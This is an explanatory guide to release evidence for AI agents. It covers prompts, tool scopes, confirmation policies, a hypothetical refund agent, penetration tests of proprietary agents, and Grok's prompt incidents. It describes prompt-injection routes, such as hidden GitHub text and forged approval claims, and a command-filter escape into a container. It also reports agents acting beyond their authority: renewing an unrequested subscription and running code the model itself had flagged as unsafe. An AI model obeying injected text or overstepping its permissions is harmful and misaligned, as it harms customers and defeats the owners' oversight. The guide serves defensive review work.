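# Release evidence for AI agents: prompts, permission scopes, confirmation policies and prohibited actions

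## What an AI agent release contains and what counts as evidence about it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot that explains a refund policy, an agent can look up the order, send the money back and email the customer. The effects of these actions last after the conversation ends, so organizations that deploy agents need a way to decide whether a given version is fit for use. A release is one such version, with a fixed combination of model, instructions, tools, permissions and surrounding software. Release evidence is the documents, configuration and test results used to decide whether to approve it.

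"AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The brief's working definition is "a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks" for a user. Writers also disagree about whether the model is part of the agent. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* counts it as one of the agent's components. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft on how existing internet standards apply to agents, treats the agent as a running program that uses a model outside itself. Under that definition, a supplier could document the agent completely without naming the model. A release has to include the model, however, because changing it can alter everything the agent does.

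### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical customer-support agent reads tickets and orders, issues refunds and emails customers. It may refund up to $100 on its own and up to $500 with a team lead's approval. It must never refund more than $500, change a payout account or email an address that is not on the ticket. Whether the agent follows these business rules depends on six parts of the release and how they fit together.

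The model takes in text and produces text. On its own it can write a sentence announcing a refund, and nothing more.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user input. For the refund agent, it would cover when a refund is due and probably the dollar limits. The operator also steers the model through other text, such as tool definitions. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company's platform inserts these into the system message, so an engineer who rewords a tool's description changes the model's instructions without editing the prompt file.

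An agent's tools are the operations it can call, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines its inputs. Its tool surface is the full set of these operations, with their inputs and effects. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers tools, and a client on the agent's side discovers and calls them. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the part of the specification that covers them, allows a server to change its tools over time and to show different tools to callers with different permissions. A copy of a tool list is therefore weak evidence unless it records when someone obtained it and with which credential.

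Credentials are the keys or tokens that identify the agent to other systems. A permission scope limits what a credential allows. For example, it may let the agent read orders but not change them. Under OAuth, the most common framework for delegated access, an authorization server outside the agent issues each permission and records it as a grant. The target system's own rules still apply. The OAuth guide *Scope* gives the example of an application that requests the "admin" scope on behalf of a user in the "customer" group. The application will not get that scope, because the user does not have it either. The agent's effective permission, meaning what it can actually do, depends on its tools, its credentials and the target system's rules together, so a reviewer will rarely find it in a single file.

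An agent's effective permissions can also exceed what anyone meant to authorize. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within limits, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. No list of scopes would have revealed this problem, so the organization needs a written policy on which actions the agent may take as well as a limit on its access.

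The harness is the software around the model that passes it instructions, runs its tool calls and applies limits. It is tempting to picture it as a cage. OpenAI warns against this: a harness provides no isolation by itself, and containment depends on the environment in which it runs and the controls around it. (Anthropic uses "harness" for the instructions and guardrails themselves, so it is worth asking a supplier which sense is meant.)

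Memory is whatever the agent keeps from earlier steps or sessions. It fits poorly with the idea of a fixed release because it continues to grow after approval. The Frontier Model Forum points out that if false information enters memory, the agent can keep acting on it long after the original source is gone. Reviewers can approve the rules for what the agent stores, but not the contents it will add later.

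### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose a customer opens a ticket about a lost parcel and wants $60 back.

1. The harness assembles the context for the model: the system prompt, the tool definitions, the ticket and any earlier results.
2. The model responds with a request to read the order. The harness runs that call and returns the order details.
3. The model now requests a refund. The request is only structured text, the name of a tool and its arguments, perhaps an order number and an amount. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own."
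4. The harness checks the request against whatever limits its developers wrote, attaches the credential and sends the call to the tool's server.
5. The server validates the inputs and the caller's access, both of which the MCP specification makes mandatory, and the payment system moves the money.
6. The result goes back to the model as new context. The model may then request the email to the customer, and the loop continues until it gives a final answer or the harness halts it.

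The model never needs the credential, and Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to it so that nobody can trick the model into disclosing a key. Developers can also reduce the number of values the model supplies. If the software already knows the order number from an earlier step, OpenAI recommends leaving that argument out of the refund tool and filling it in with code, so the model can't get it wrong.

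Now make the request $700. Several parts could stop it, with very different reliability.

The model might decline because the system prompt forbids refunds of that size. This is the least dependable barrier, since a stranger wrote the ticket and could have included a prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that the model takes as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum separates direct injection, in which the user types the malicious text, from indirect injection, in which the text is in a web page, document or tool output. A support ticket can fit either category, because it is both the customer's message and material for the agent to process. For example, a customer could write that a supervisor has already authorized $700. Anthropic trains its models to recognize such attacks, monitors traffic for them and brings in outside testers, but says that even together these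 safeguards don't guarantee protection.

The harness can compare 700 with 500 and block the call, using ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. The Frontier Model Forum groups the harness with the model among the layers that fail in hard-to-predict ways, yet also calls the harness a natural point for enforcement. Both descriptions seem right, because a predictable check still receives unpredictable requests. But a harness can only stop calls that pass through it. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operator's software usually receives notice of those calls after they have finished.

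Outside the harness, the authorization server can withhold permission, but a general permission to "issue refunds" covers a $700 refund as well as a $60 one. The payment system can reject any refund above $500, regardless of who requests it or why. This follows OpenAI's recommendation to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A server can also hold a call open while it waits for a response. In the July 2026 revision of MCP, a tool can request input from the user partway through a call, and Model Context Protocol (2026) gives a confirmation as an example. This would suit a $300 refund, which has to wait for the team lead, but not a $700 refund, which should be rejected even if someone approves it.

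A line in a document stating that the agent never refunds more than $500 does not establish which part of the system enforces that limit, and this is the main question. If only the system prompt enforces it, the limit depends entirely on the model following the prompt.

### What release evidence includes

Practitioners use the phrase "release evidence", but no standard defines it. Tools have begun to adopt it, including Agents Shipgate, an open-source scanner that produces a "Release Evidence Packet". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that NIST AI 300-1, a draft documentation guide from the US standards institute, covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. The guide has no defined field for an approval step or a refund limit. Organizations therefore have to decide for themselves what to include, and a workable set has seven items.

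| Item | What it would contain for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The exact system prompt, plus the tool descriptions that reach the model with it |
| Tool surface | Every action the agent can call, with inputs and effects |
| Permission scopes | What each credential allows, for instance reading orders without changing them |
| Confirmation policy | Refunds of $100 to $500 wait for a team lead, and on what information the team lead decides |
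| Prohibited actions | Refunds above $500, changes to a payout account, email to an address not on the ticket |
| Test results | What the agent did when testers gave it, say, a ticket demanding $700 |
| Named owner | The person who answers for the agent |

Without an accountable owner, nobody can confirm that $500 is the limit the business intended, or decide what to do when a test contradicts the policy. OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs starts with an inventory of each agent's accountable owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take.

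Teams often put much of this into a manifest, a machine-readable file that declares the agent's purpose, tools, scopes and policies, but declaring a limit does not enforce it. MCP's tool annotations, labels with which a server can mark a tool as, for example, read-only, have the same problem on a smaller scale. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The project treats the labels as hints, useful for deciding when to ask a user for confirmation, and leaves guarantees to deterministic controls such as sandboxing or network restrictions.

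### Configuration, test results and run records

Prompts, tool lists, scopes and policies are declared configuration, which a reviewer can use to work out what the agent could do. Zhao illustrates the limits of this evidence with a hypothetical case. A firm says that a person approves every external email its document agent sends, and an auditor wants to check this for March. The auditor has only the manifest, which includes an approval step and doesn't restrict recipients' domains. The auditor can find that the agent may email any domain, although its task involves a single outside counsel, but cannot tell whether a person approved the March emails, because a configuration does not record which emails were sent.

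Configuration is most useful for ruling things out. If none of the refund agent's tools or credentials can reach payout accounts by any route, a reviewer can dismiss that danger without running anything, provided the declared configuration matches the deployed one. Configuration is much less useful for assessing the agent's judgment. For example, an agent that sends $90 to every customer who asks would stay within the $100 limit on each refund it makes alone.

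Test results are evidence of what the agent did in trials. Testers might give it invented tickets, some with injected instructions, and count how often it wrongly requests a refund. Before a first release, these results are the only direct evidence of the agent's behavior. However, they come from tickets the testers chose, and Zhao lists whether results transfer to a new deployment among the things an evaluation cannot settle.

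Test results also depend on whether testers count attempted actions or only completed effects, a distinction OpenAI draws. Suppose a ticket containing injected instructions leads the model to request a $700 refund, which the payment system rejects because it exceeds the limit. A test report that gives only the number of improper refunds paid would show a pass, and the reviewer would not learn that the model had followed the injected instructions and that only one control prevented the payment.

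Run records are logs of what the agent did in use. OpenAI's minimum for them includes who started the work, which agent acted, its task, the tool action and its destination, any approvals and the resulting effect. Only these records can establish, for example, whether a team lead approved a particular $300 refund last Tuesday. A log's weight as evidence depends on which system wrote it, so audits compare more than one. Zhao separates the agent's own log from those of the authorization server and the gateway that carries out the action.

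A new agent has no run records, so reviewers have to judge it by its configuration and tests. A later version has records from its predecessor, but how much they apply depends on what changed, so version identifiers are important. To support the claim that the deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao requires that run records identify the model, the tool schemas and each versioned control, and that these identifiers match the ones in force. Test results need the same identifiers. Otherwise a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent that turned down the $700 ticket is the one now up for approval.

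## How the review differs from a conventional software security review

Most organizations that deploy agents already review software before release, and putting the agent through the same review is an obvious first step. That review finds real problems, but it relies on developers having decided in advance what the program can do, and an agent's developers have only partly done so.

The Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommended practices from NIST, is a good reference point for the conventional process. The project's web page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as final in April 2026. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft of the next version, adds practices for reliable updates and continuous improvement. NIST does not intend the framework as a checklist, so the steps below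 are one reasonable selection, in an order a team might follow.

### The conventional review, step by step

Suppose the company in the refund example had built a web form instead of an agent. The customer would pick an order and a reason from two menus, then code would check the refund rules and issue the refund.

1. The team draws up a threat model, which covers who might attack the form, what they could reach through it and which parts of the design would stop them. Booth and colleagues recommend that a qualified person who took no part in the design, an automated process, or both then check the design against those risks.
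2. A colleague reads the source code for mistakes, such as a refund check that runs in the customer's browser, where the customer can switch it off.
3. Scanners look for what people miss. Static analysis examines the code without running it and flags known dangerous patterns. Dynamic testing runs the program. It often includes fuzzing, in which a tool feeds in large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether any of them break something.
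4. The team produces a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the program's components and of the components inside those. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, the company can look up whether it uses that library. The current baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in other countries. It has a weakness as evidence, which is that it includes no test for missing components, as TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out.
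5. The build system records which source code and which build process produced the released program. This record is the build provenance. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, grades such records. At its lowest build level the record only has to exist, while higher levels require a hosted build service to sign it and to protect the build from tampering.
6. Penetration testers attack the running form as a criminal would. Booth and colleagues suggest this for high-risk scenarios, if the organization has the resources.
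7. Someone signs off. The draft framework's examples include a single leader or team accountable for releasing software, and a record of every approval, rejection and request for an exception.

All seven steps apply to the refund agent as well, but each leaves out something that affects what the agent does.

| Step | Refund form | What the refund agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who can reach the form and what they can submit | Every text the agent reads, and the sequences of actions it could choose |
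| Code review | Source code and configuration | Prompts and tool descriptions, which change behavior without a code change |
| Static and dynamic scanning | Dangerous code patterns and malformed inputs | Well-formed tickets that lead the model to a bad decision |
| Dependency list | Libraries and their versions | The model, the prompts and the outside tool servers |
| Build provenance | Proof of which source produced the program | Parts that can change without a build, such as a hosted model |
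| Penetration test | Flaws that an attacker can usually reproduce at will | Attacks that work on some attempts and fail on others |
| Sign-off | Known flaws, fixed or accepted | A tolerable failure rate, and a decision on what the agent may do |

### Where an agent breaks the old assumptions

Plain-language text partly determines what an agent does, and that text can change while the code stays the same. Editing a refund agent's prompt from "refund when the carrier confirms the loss" to "refund when the customer reports a loss" could change the outcome of thousands of tickets. If the prompt is stored in an admin console and not in the code repository, code reviewers never see the edit, and a static analyzer could do little with it in either place. Booth and colleagues let each organization decide what counts as human-readable code, which allows a partial fix. A company can declare its prompts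 to be code and require the owner's approval for each change, so that someone reads the new wording before it takes effect. Even then, no scanner can determine which tickets will have a different outcome.

The same ticket can also lead to different actions on different runs. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the refund agent might pay a claim on Monday and ask for more details when an identical claim arrives on Tuesday. Booth and colleagues recommend the standard practice of writing a test for each previously reported vulnerability, so that the error doesn't come back unnoticed. One passing run of that test is good evidence that the bug is gone from the refund form, but it shows only that the agent can behave correctly.

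Some test results are therefore rates. If testers submit the $700 ticket 200 times and the model requests the refund in three of those runs, someone must decide whether 1.5% is tolerable before the agent can pass or fail. That decision depends partly on whether the payment system would block the requests. Tests of the payment system's limit are still pass or fail, because the system should reject every $700 refund and a single payment would mean it has a bug.

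Access reviews often check permissions one at a time, which works badly when the agent chooses the order of its actions. The refund agent is allowed to read orders and to email the address on the ticket. If a stranger opens a ticket, quotes someone else's order number and asks the agent to confirm the delivery address, the agent can read the order and email that customer's delivery address to the stranger, using only actions it is allowed to take. The refund form could do this only if a developer had coded that path, and a code reviewer could then have found it.

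OpenAI recommends testing capabilities in combination as well as alone, and its example is the same pairing of access to sensitive data with a way to send messages out. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related warning sign that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", meaning access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. One proposed remedy is to forbid any agent from having all three. The refund agent needs all three, so the company would have to narrow one of them instead, for instance by having the order tool return only orders belonging to the person who opened the ticket.

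The stranger's ticket also shows how data can affect the behavior of the program that reads it, a problem that ordinary software has too. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field. Developers can reliably prevent this by passing the command and the customer's text to the database separately. For any interface that accepts input, Booth and colleagues similarly advise using well-structured formats that are easy to validate. The refund form does this with menus. The agent can't, because its purpose is to read whatever customers write, and the model receives its instructions and the ticket as one body of text. So the threat model has to include the path from each text the agent reads to the actions that text could trigger, which the form didn't have. OpenAI suggests tracing that path and then identifying an independent control that limits the effect.

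The dependency list and the build record omit parts of the agent. An ordinary inventory of libraries would not include the refund agent's prompt or the scopes of its credentials. CISA and its partners apply their minimum elements to AI software but note that AI systems may need additional ones, and in May 2026 the agency published separate guidance on AI with its G7 partners. The build record covers only what the company builds, so it would not show a supplier's update to a model it hosts or a new tool description that an MCP server delivers while the agent is running.

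### One invoice, handled three ways

OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would process an approved invoice, and then how each would handle the lapsing document-signing subscription described earlier. They differ little on the routine invoice. The employee reviews and submits it, the software matches it against fixed rules and processes it, and the agent interprets the request and uses its approved tools to get the same result.

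The employee, the software and the agent handle the subscription renewal differently. The employee recognizes it as a new commitment and refers it to someone with the authority to decide. The software stops because a renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may attempt the payment so that it can keep processing invoices.

Conventional software needs no rule against entering into contracts if it has no code for doing so, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading the code. An agent with a payment tool can renew a subscription unless someone removes that ability. The agent's reviewer therefore has to look for limits that ordinary software has by default, as well as for mistakes. OpenAI proposes tying the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval before new commitments, so that routine invoices still go through without delay.

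The comparison is an illustration, not based on measurements, and it makes employees and rule-based software look better than they are. Employees sometimes pay fraudulent invoices, and rule-based software would probably pay for the renewal too if an approved vendor sent an ordinary invoice for it. But the software would not find the lapsing subscription by itself and decide that paying would help. None of the seven conventional steps checks for that kind of behavior.

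### Two penetration tests of proprietary agents

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) offers some direct evidence on how agents fare under conventional security testing. It describes two tests that Eykholt and Kirat's team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products. The team found weaknesses similar to those in earlier research, which had mostly looked at open-source agents, even though companies with stricter coding standards and formal reviews could reasonably have been expected to do better.

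The first target was an assistant that helps developers fix bugs reported on GitHub, the code-hosting site. A developer tags a bug report, and one or more agents locate the faulty code. Other agents can then draft a fix, which appears as a comment or as a proposed change for a person to approve. The testers had the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a copy running in an isolated environment. They considered an attacker who could only read code and file bug reports, and another who could also change the code in a repository.

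An attacker needed only the ability to file reports. When a report contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct, so a false report could steer the proposed fix. An attacker could also hide instructions in text that GitHub does not display but the assistant still processes, so the developer who tagged the report would notice nothing odd. The assistant also had a tool for running system commands. Its developers had limited the tool to an approved list, but some commands on the list could launch other programs, and the testers used those commands to gain control of the container in which the assistant ran. The container was poorly isolated, so they could also reach stored copies of other repositories.

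The second target was a platform on which users build their own agents. The testers acted as a legitimate user trying to reach the underlying machines through an agent. Two of the platform's tools let them run any code they chose. With one, the model identified the requested code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The other had a debugging feature that ran users' code without involving the model. The environment did not restrict outbound connections, and it contained certificates and internal system details. It also kept data from earlier sessions, which created a risk that one user could read another's data.

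A conventional review could have caught most of the flaws that made these attacks serious. Open outbound connections, leftover certificates, storage that persists between users, an exposed debugging feature and an incomplete command filter are all familiar problems that reviewers know how to check for. Eykholt and colleagues say that many agent vulnerabilities belong to classes long known from other systems. An ordinary review would probably have missed the assistant's trust in false bug reports, because no line of code was wrong. The hidden text is harder to classify. Security testers know to look for differences between what a person approves and what a program processes, but they would have looked here only if they already saw bug reports as a possible source of instructions.

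The testers interviewed the teams afterwards and found part of the reason the developers' own reviews had left the familiar problems in place. The developers had assumed that the cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it already hosted other applications. Those applications had fixed functions, while the agents generated and ran code in response to outside text. The existing monitoring didn't flag the attacks because the activity came from a trusted internal service rather than an external address. Booth and colleagues advise reviewing a third-party component again when a team plans to use it in a substantially different way. If the developers had applied the same rule to their hosting environment, they would have had to reconsider whether it was secure enough.

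One team's tests of two products can't show how common such flaws are, and both tests are more than a year old. To see whether practice had improved, Eykholt and colleagues also analyzed the design of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. They found many more defenses, including isolated containers for running tools and approved lists at several levels. However, the main session still ran outside any container by default. The rules had also become so complex that users could write a policy they didn't intend, and a configuration audit can miss this error because the policy is valid.

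### How much of conventional review carries over

The IBM tests could be read as an argument for doing the conventional security review properly before inventing a new one, and several organizations lean toward that view. The Frontier Model Forum holds that established frameworks, including NIST's, remain relevant for securing infrastructure, and that conventional controls suit an agent's environment and the tools it can reach. It reasons that these layers determine how much damage an injected instruction can do. The instruction may achieve little if the agent is tightly isolated and has narrow permissions, but it could expose private data if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

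OpenAI likewise expects security leaders to find the underlying concepts familiar and recommends established threat-modeling methods. In its view, the largest change is that teams should treat the agent as an actor inside the organization as well as a service that calls a model. CIS and SAFECode (2026), two nonprofit security organizations, take a similar position on the related question of AI-written code, which they want to go through the same testing and review as code written by people.

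This view seems right about containment, as the GitHub assistant shows. A false bug report by itself could produce a bad suggestion, which a developer might still have rejected. Gaining control of the container and access to other repositories also required ordinary flaws in the command tool and the hosting environment.

The same sources also accept that the old methods have limits. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the designers of common identity standards, including OAuth, assumed that applications would behave predictably. Eykholt and colleagues consider role-based access control, which grants permissions by job role, insufficient for agents. They propose that each access decision also depend on the user, the data and the task. NIST has published a supplement to its framework for AI, but the added practices are specific to developing AI models and don't address configuring an agent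 around a finished model.

How much containment protects a company depends on what its agent is for. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that may propose a fix but may not merge it. If hidden instructions lead that agent to write a harmful change, the change is not merged unless someone else accepts it, so conventional controls are mostly sufficient. The refund agent is a harder case because its job is to pay out money. Even in a sealed environment with the narrowest possible credentials, it could send $60 to someone whose parcel had arrived, because access control cannot distinguish a deserved refund from an undeserved one.

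The company still needs every conventional step, because the agent's firmest limits are ordinary code, which can have bugs. For example, the payment system's $500 check might compare the number but ignore the currency, or it might not run on refunds that come through an older interface. Code review, scanning and penetration testing can find such mistakes and establish that the $500 limit works. But a team could pass all of them without considering what the agent does when a stranger asks for a customer's address, or measuring how often it pays claims under $100 that it should have refused.

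## Prompts and other written instructions

The model uses its instructions, the ticket and the order to assess whether a $60 claim is genuine, so the reviewer needs to see every instruction the model receives.

### The inventory of instruction texts

When people ask for "the prompt", they usually mean the system prompt. Several other texts also affect an agent's behavior, and reviewers can miss any of them.

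| Text | Example in the refund agent | Why reviewers miss it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | When a refund is due, and the dollar limits | Staff may edit it in an admin console, outside the code repository |
| Tool descriptions | "Sends money back to the original payment method" | They are in the tool's code or come from a supplier's server |
| Skill files, which the agent loads for one kind of task | Steps for handling damaged goods | They stay out of sight until a ticket of that kind arrives |
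| Sub-agent instructions, for a second model run that takes over part of the task | "Describe the damage in this photograph" | They are in a separate file, which may not repeat the main prompt's limits |
| Harness messages | "Continue until the ticket is resolved", added after each step | Developers think of them as code |
| Templates | "The customer wrote:", followed by the ticket | The file has a blank where the outside text will go |
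| Assembly settings | A switch that adds the holiday returns policy in December | They contain no instructions themselves |

Commercial agents are built from the same kinds of text. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, can keep working until it reaches a goal the user sets. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that this feature depends mainly on two prompt files, which the program inserts at the end of a turn.

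A published system prompt may be only a small part of the instructions a model receives. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) examines 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed. For five Claude models, it compares the text Anthropic publishes with a leaked version. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the difference was material about tools. Nobody has verified the leaked texts, and in one of the five pairs the two versions matched poorly. If the averages are roughly right, someone given only the published text would see about 15% of the full prompt.

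### The text the model receives

Reviewers need both the source files, which show what the model could receive, and the assembled text that it receives on a particular run. The harness produces this text by filling in the templates, adding the tool descriptions and applying the settings. The source files alone are not enough, because files that are harmless separately can cause problems when combined, and a change in code can alter the instructions while every prompt file stays the same.

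In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a change to code upstream of the bot had unexpectedly put a set of deprecated instructions into use for 16 hours. Staff then experimented with the instructions and blamed three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, at the expense of its core values.

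A reviewer comparing the assembled text from before and after the update would have seen the old instructions reappear, but might not have recognized the problem, because two of the three lines read like ordinary style advice.

A partial copy can also make a change look bigger than it is. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (September 2026), Willison compared the published prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The older prompt let the model use a special tool to end an abusive conversation after a warning. The newer one doesn't mention the tool, so Anthropic seemed to have dropped the feature. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules for using the tool and attributed them to a block of text added after the core prompt. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but an assembled copy of the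 prompt would have shown whether those rules were there.

The refund team can get such copies by having the harness save the exact request it sends to the model. One ticket isn't enough, because different tickets trigger different templates and skill files. A reasonable sample might include a ticket about a lost parcel, one about damaged goods, one with the holiday setting switched on, and one so long that the harness has to cut something. The copies may still be incomplete if the model's supplier adds its own text after the request arrives.

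### Reading a prompt as a reviewer

Suppose the refund agent's assembled text includes these lines, all in the system prompt.

```
1  You are the support agent for an online shop. Answer questions
   about orders and issue refunds.
2  Resolve every ticket in your first reply.
3  If a claim is unclear, ask for details before acting.
4  Refund up to $100 when the carrier's tracking shows that the
   parcel is lost. Pass other claims to staff.
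5  Refunds above $100 need a team lead's approval. Never refund
   more than $500.
6  Only email the address on the ticket.
7  If the refund tool fails, retry with the backup key EXAMPLE-7741.
8  The customer wrote: [TICKET TEXT]
```

The reviewer can start by comparing the stated purpose in line 1 with the list of tools. The agent has to read orders, issue refunds and send email. If it also has a tool for editing customer accounts, someone should explain why, particularly as it must never change a payout account. The comparison can also reveal missing tools. Line 4 relies on carrier tracking, and if no tool returns tracking data, the model cannot apply the rule and may rely on what the ticket says.

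Lines 2 and 3 conflict because the agent cannot resolve an unclear claim in its first reply and also wait for details. The model has to pick one, and paying is the quickest way to resolve a ticket. Conflicts like this may be common. Patsakis and colleagues found 85 prompts containing both language that tells the model to ask clarifying questions and language that tells it not to. They don't count these as proven contradictions, since the two instructions might apply in different situations. A word search can find possible conflicts, but a person who knows the business has to decide which instruction should take priority.

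Line 7 contains a secret, which belongs in the harness and not in anything the model reads. Scanners help find secrets, but their results need checking. When Patsakis and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf scanner over their collection, it reported possible secrets in four prompts, but inspection showed that all four contained only instructions about handling keys.

Line 8 of the template inserts the ticket, which contains a stranger's words, into the system prompt. Models are supposed to weigh instructions by their source. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces a ranking that puts system messages first, the user's messages second and tool outputs last. Line 8 therefore gives the ticket the same rank as the company's rules. The team should move the ticket to a lower-ranked position, which reduces the risk of injection but doesn't remove it, because models follow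 the ranking imperfectly. The reviewer should then mark every other place where outside text enters, such as order notes, attachment names and the reports of sub-agents that have read customers' files.

That leaves the sentences that promise a limit. For each one, the reviewer asks what would happen if the model ignored it.

| Sentence in the prompt | Question | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Never refund more than $500 | What rejects a request for $501? | The payment system does |
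| Refunds above $100 need approval | What holds a $300 request until the team lead answers? | Nothing, because the refund tool accepts it straight away |
| Only email the address on the ticket | Can the model supply another address? | Yes, the email tool takes any address |
| Refund when tracking shows a loss | What checks the tracking? | Only the model |

Models break written rules in experiments, so the last three findings all need action. The team can fix the email problem by having code fill in the address. Code could also check the tracking status before a refund goes through, but claims that need judgment would still depend on the model, and the reviewer has to rely on tests for those.

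### One changed sentence

Suppose the team fixes these problems and the agent goes into use. A month later an engineer edits the refund rule.

```
- Refund up to $100 when the carrier's tracking shows that the
  parcel is lost.
+ Refund up to $100 when the carrier's tracking or the customer's
  account shows that the parcel is lost.
```

The engineer meant the account record, where staff note losses that the carrier reports by phone. But "account" can also mean a description of what happened, so the model could interpret the new sentence as permission to pay anyone who describes a lost parcel. An automated check for changes to tools, scopes or dollar limits would find none, and a busy reviewer could miss the problem because the edit adds only four words.

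*The Policy Diff Before You Ship an Agent Change*, a practitioner's blog post by my-slops, recommends putting a short description of the change in behavior beside the change in wording. Its template covers what the agent may now do, changes in permissions, changes in when a person gets involved, and the main risk. The version below adds three rows.

| | Summary of the change |
|---|---|
| Behavior | The agent may refund up to $100 without tracking evidence. On the widest reading, the customer's word is enough |
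| Permissions | No change to tools, scopes or dollar limits |
| Escalation | The agent now pays some claims that it used to pass to staff |
| Main risk | Repeated false claims of less than $100, with no cap on the total |
| Enforcement | None outside the model |
| Tests needed | Claims of loss where tracking shows delivery, with and without a staff note in the account record |
| Approval | The manager responsible for the refund budget |

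Much of the benefit comes from writing the summary. To fill in the first row, the engineer has to decide what "account" means, and would probably change the sentence to "or a carrier report in the customer's account record".

Summaries become more useful as the diffs get longer. In Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models, Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed between consecutive versions. Willison has an OpenAI model summarize the changes to Claude's prompts, mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to describe instructions that might be influencing it. The summary for Fable 5.1 included some deleted rules, which are easy to overlook in a long diff. A machine-written summary makes a good first draft, but it could miss the second meaning of "account", as the engineer did.

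The summary describes the expected changes, and the team can check them by running the old and new prompts on the same tickets. An overall score can hide changes, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) follows individual test cases through successive prompt revisions for this reason. If the new refund prompt fixes 12 tickets out of 200 and breaks 11, the score rises by only half a percentage point. The reviewer should read the 11 broken tickets, since they could all be false refund claims that the agent now pays.

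All of this requires the team to keep every version of every text in the inventory, along with the settings that combine them. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) lists questions developers ask about prompts, including which version was used for a specific run and how two versions differ in behavior. The team can't answer either question from the system prompt's version number alone if somebody has reworded a tool description in the meantime.

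### Prompt changes that bypass review

A version history is of little use if someone can change the live prompt without going through it. Grok had two failures of this kind in 2025, before the July incident.

In February 2025, users on X noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company to confirm it (Fortune, 2025).

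In May, Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. VentureBeat reproduced xAI's statement, which attributed the replies to an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values. Someone had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on each change. VentureBeat noted that xAI did not say who had made the unauthorized change, exactly what it contained or how it got past the review.

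The extra checks address the cause most directly, because a technical barrier can stop a bad instruction from taking effect. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders spot a bad instruction only once it is public. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) recommends access controls on prompt management, so that every change is authorized and traceable. For the refund agent, this could mean that the production system loads instructions only from the reviewed repository and that nobody can approve their own edit. The release evidence would then include a list of who can change each text and a test in which someone tries and fails to edit the live prompt directly.

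Neither safeguard would necessarily have prevented the July incident, which xAI traced to a code update. xAI was publishing its prompts by then, but Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, could not find the line about political correctness in the published history. Willison blamed a manual publishing process and urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. The repository did record the repairs, and Neumann and colleagues show that xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims on July 9 and added a similar one back three days later.

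### Who should see the prompts

xAI's position before these incidents was that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. SpaceXAI, as the company's GitHub page now calls it, still listed the prompt repository in August 2026. The files there are templates, so readers have to work out the assembled text for themselves.

Anthropic publishes current and earlier prompts for its Claude chat apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these cover one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Willison regrets that Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts for its agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. These products can do more than the chat apps, but the published prompts reveal less about them.

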